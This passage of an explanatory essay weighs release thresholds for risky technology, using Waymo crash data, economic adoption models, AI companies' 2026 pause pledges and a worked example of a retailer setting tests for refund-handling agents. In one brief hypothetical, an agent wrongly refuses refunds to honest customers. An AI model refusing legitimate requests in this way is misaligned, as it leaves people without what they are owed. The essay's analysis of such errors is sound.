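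This is a forecast based on the assumption that the cars improve mainly by driving many miles, and that waiting therefore slows their improvement. Kalra thought the best policy probably lay between the two, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said that he had no influence on the work.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its cars and ran them as taxis in a limited number of cities. This was a restricted release, which neither policy describes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US car insurers, compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in four of those cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes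 of the kind people report to police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

The IIHS data cover 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles through June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

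These results support an earlier release than the "nearly perfect" policy would have allowed, at least for this company in these cities. They give weaker support to the premise about mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was about the same after nearly 40 times as many miles, though the studies used different methods and the company may have moved into harder areas as its cars improved. Even so, a fleet of about 4,000 taxis was enough to far exceed RAND's starting point of 10%.

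Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to test the forecast of lives saved. US drivers have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so they would have had only three or four over the same distance. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object to comparing new cars with all human-driven ones, including old cars without automatic emergency braking. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the current crash reporting system too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

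### Models of gradual adoption

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the choice for AI as a whole in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it does, some industries that have already switched can't switch back.

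An industry should adopt the technology only if

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the industry is stuck

Here *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more industries should adopt over time. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If a disaster would cost each industry between one and five times its output, full adoption should take about 40 years.

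That is for a technology that grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, while a short delay loses little of a very large future benefit. This holds only when potential damage is large. In industries where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

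In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-damage industries choose freely whether to adopt it while keeping it out of high-damage ones until the risk has fallen, which amounts to a tiered threshold with a planned review.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few industries use the technology, so it can learn while it waits, whereas RAND assumes that learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more, and ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution. For AI agents, which assumption holds probably depends on the risk. A laboratory can find out whether a model can attack computer networks, but the retailer won't learn how the fraudsters who target it behave until an agent handles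 real claims.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then decides from any trial results whether to release the system or withdraw it. A tax on expected harm works less well in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. All these papers derive a best policy from assumptions, so they can show which assumptions affect the policy but can't confirm that those assumptions are true.

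### Errors that reviewers see

False releases are recorded, while false restrictions mostly leave no record. Driverless cars show the same imbalance. Waymo must report every physical contact to the US government, and Infobae counts 797 such crashes in six months, most of which probably did little harm. Waymo also estimates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Each reported crash has a date and a place, but the 841 figure is a difference between two rates, so nobody knows which people escaped injury.

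This imbalance can mislead even a conscientious reviewer. If the retailer changes from the permissive test to the strict one, false releases fall from 3 to 0.5, but total errors rise from 7.5 to 27.5. Suppose the reviewer hears about every false release but only a tenth of the false restrictions. The change then appears to add 2.25 false restrictions instead of 22.5, and the break-even ratio appears to be 0.9 instead of 9. The reviewer would choose the strict test even if the two kinds of error were equally harmful.

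As a partial remedy, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients estimate the harm from both errors, while officials keep the final decision. The retailer could similarly ask its customer-service staff to state how much each month of waiting harms customers.

False releases can stay hidden too. If an agent wrongly refuses refunds to honest customers, many will give up without complaining. Reviewers then underestimate how often both errors happen, so the retailer can't assume that its bias is towards caution.

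### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's pledge

A developer faces the opposite pressure, because it loses sales when it holds a model back. With 10% of systems unsafe, a developer that bears only a fifth of the harm from a false release would choose the strict test only if the total loss from a false release were more than 45 times that from a false restriction, rather than nine times. This pressure may not cancel out a reviewer's caution, since the same company can be too slow to approve an internal tool and too quick to release a product.

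Competition also pushes developers to loosen their thresholds. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This resembles Anthropic's earlier argument that its own model would add little risk once a rival had released an equally dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous kind of model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe once any company releases it, and there is an 80% chance that a rival will release one soon anyway. A company that pauses then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. It also loses revenue, and perhaps some influence over how others behave.

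There are good objections to this argument. The 80% could change, because each rival's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, and all of them might prefer a joint pause to a joint release. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it gains by deciding that the lead isn't. And a pledge to pause is most useful when competition gives the company a strong reason to keep going, but under the new condition the pledge mostly lapses in those cases. The argument for the new condition is sound if a rival's equally dangerous model is already on sale, but much weaker if that model is only forecast.

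Companies still paused voluntarily after the change, although the website Transformer titled its article on it *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and later declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But these decisions came after incidents or tests had exposed a problem. They show that companies will stop for a visible failure, which is less than the old pledge required.

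In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The other two need agreement among rivals.

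On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among its terms. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may make a company test its systems more honestly, but the reported terms don't include a shared threshold at which every signatory would hold back, so each company still has the same reason to fear pausing alone.

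### The case for permissive thresholds

The 22.5 extra false restrictions are only part of the retailer's loss from a strict test. The test also takes more work and delays the safe systems that pass it. Suppose the extra review of each system is as bad as a tenth of a false restriction, and the delay to each safe system that passes is as bad as a fifth of one. Over 100 systems, review then adds the equivalent of 10 false restrictions and delay adds 12.6, which doubles the break-even ratio from 9 to 18. If only 1% of systems are unsafe, the ratio rises from 99 to about 194.

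Review costs also fall hardest on small suppliers. If some small suppliers with safe agents give up, the retailer will have fewer agents to choose from, and perhaps worse ones.

A strict threshold also prolongs the failures of current practice, such as clerks' mistakes and the deaths in ordinary crashes that RAND counted.

Many false releases are also easy to correct. In the medium tier, where a false release causes a loss of 20, a rehearsed rollback that prevents two-thirds of the loss would reduce it to about 6.7, and the permissive test would become the better choice. Spending on faster detection might protect customers more than spending on a stricter test.

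Permissive rules leave room to learn what the real problems are. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that governments should often wait to see where problems arise before they write rules for AI. A bad law can be as hard to withdraw as a bad product, so the usual argument for delaying products can also apply to laws. Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it happens. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares such liability with other forms of regulation and finds that the best approach depends critically on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits.

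The case for permissive thresholds applies only where that condition holds. Liability deters a company only if victims can trace the harm to the company and it can afford to pay. Rollback helps only if the harm is slower than the response. Most wrong refunds meet both requirements, so permissive thresholds suit the low tier and much of the medium tier. A released model that helps someone make a biological weapon meets neither, and any lessons from experience would come only after an attack.

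### Setting, testing and revising a threshold

To set a threshold for each tier, the retailer needs to estimate the cost of a false release, the cost of a false restriction, and the share of proposed systems that are unsafe. Managers often resist putting a number on the costs, but their past decisions imply a ratio between the two. If they have used the strict test while 10% of systems were unsafe, they have in effect treated a false release as more than nine times as costly as a false restriction. Montazerhodjat and Lo apply the same method to the regulator. They find that trials with the usual 2.5% threshold would be optimal only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 to 0.04 and roughly 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

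The retailer can then measure its error rates before relying on them. It could give reviewers a mix of systems with known faults and others with long, clean records, without telling them which are which. If reviewers stop 19 of 20 faulty systems, the best estimate of their detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to almost 100%. The retailer should also measure how often they stop systems with clean records, an error rate that organisations are more likely to forget.

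Outcomes in use are easy to record for released systems but hard to record for those that were held back. The strict test stops 36 or 37 systems in 100, and the retailer could run a random dozen of these in shadow mode for a few months. If the estimates are right, about nine of the dozen will prove sound. In the low tier, the retailer could also run some of them live at a small scale to see how customers and fraudsters respond. In the high tier, it should use only shadow mode, even though it will learn less about its false restrictions.

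A single year's results shouldn't move the threshold much. Even if the strict test works as intended, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 10 unsafe systems gets through. A retailer that tightens its test after every such failure will keep tightening it, because no comparable event ever prompts it to loosen the test. It should therefore review the threshold on fixed dates, weighing both kinds of error. However, if an incident does much more harm than the retailer assumed a false release would, the estimate was wrong and the retailer should tighten the threshold at once. A looser threshold should apply only to later proposals, so that nobody can lower it to rescue a system already under review.

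Suppose the retailer judges one medium-tier false release to be as bad as 12 false restrictions, and finds 10 unsafe systems among its first 100 and 4 among the next 100. Across all 200, 7% are unsafe, which raises the break-even ratio from 9 to about 13, so the permissive test now looks slightly better than the strict one. But with only 200 systems, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%, and the break-even ratio from 8 to 24. Across that range, the halfway pass mark is the best of the three or close to it. The retailer should move to it and count again the following year.
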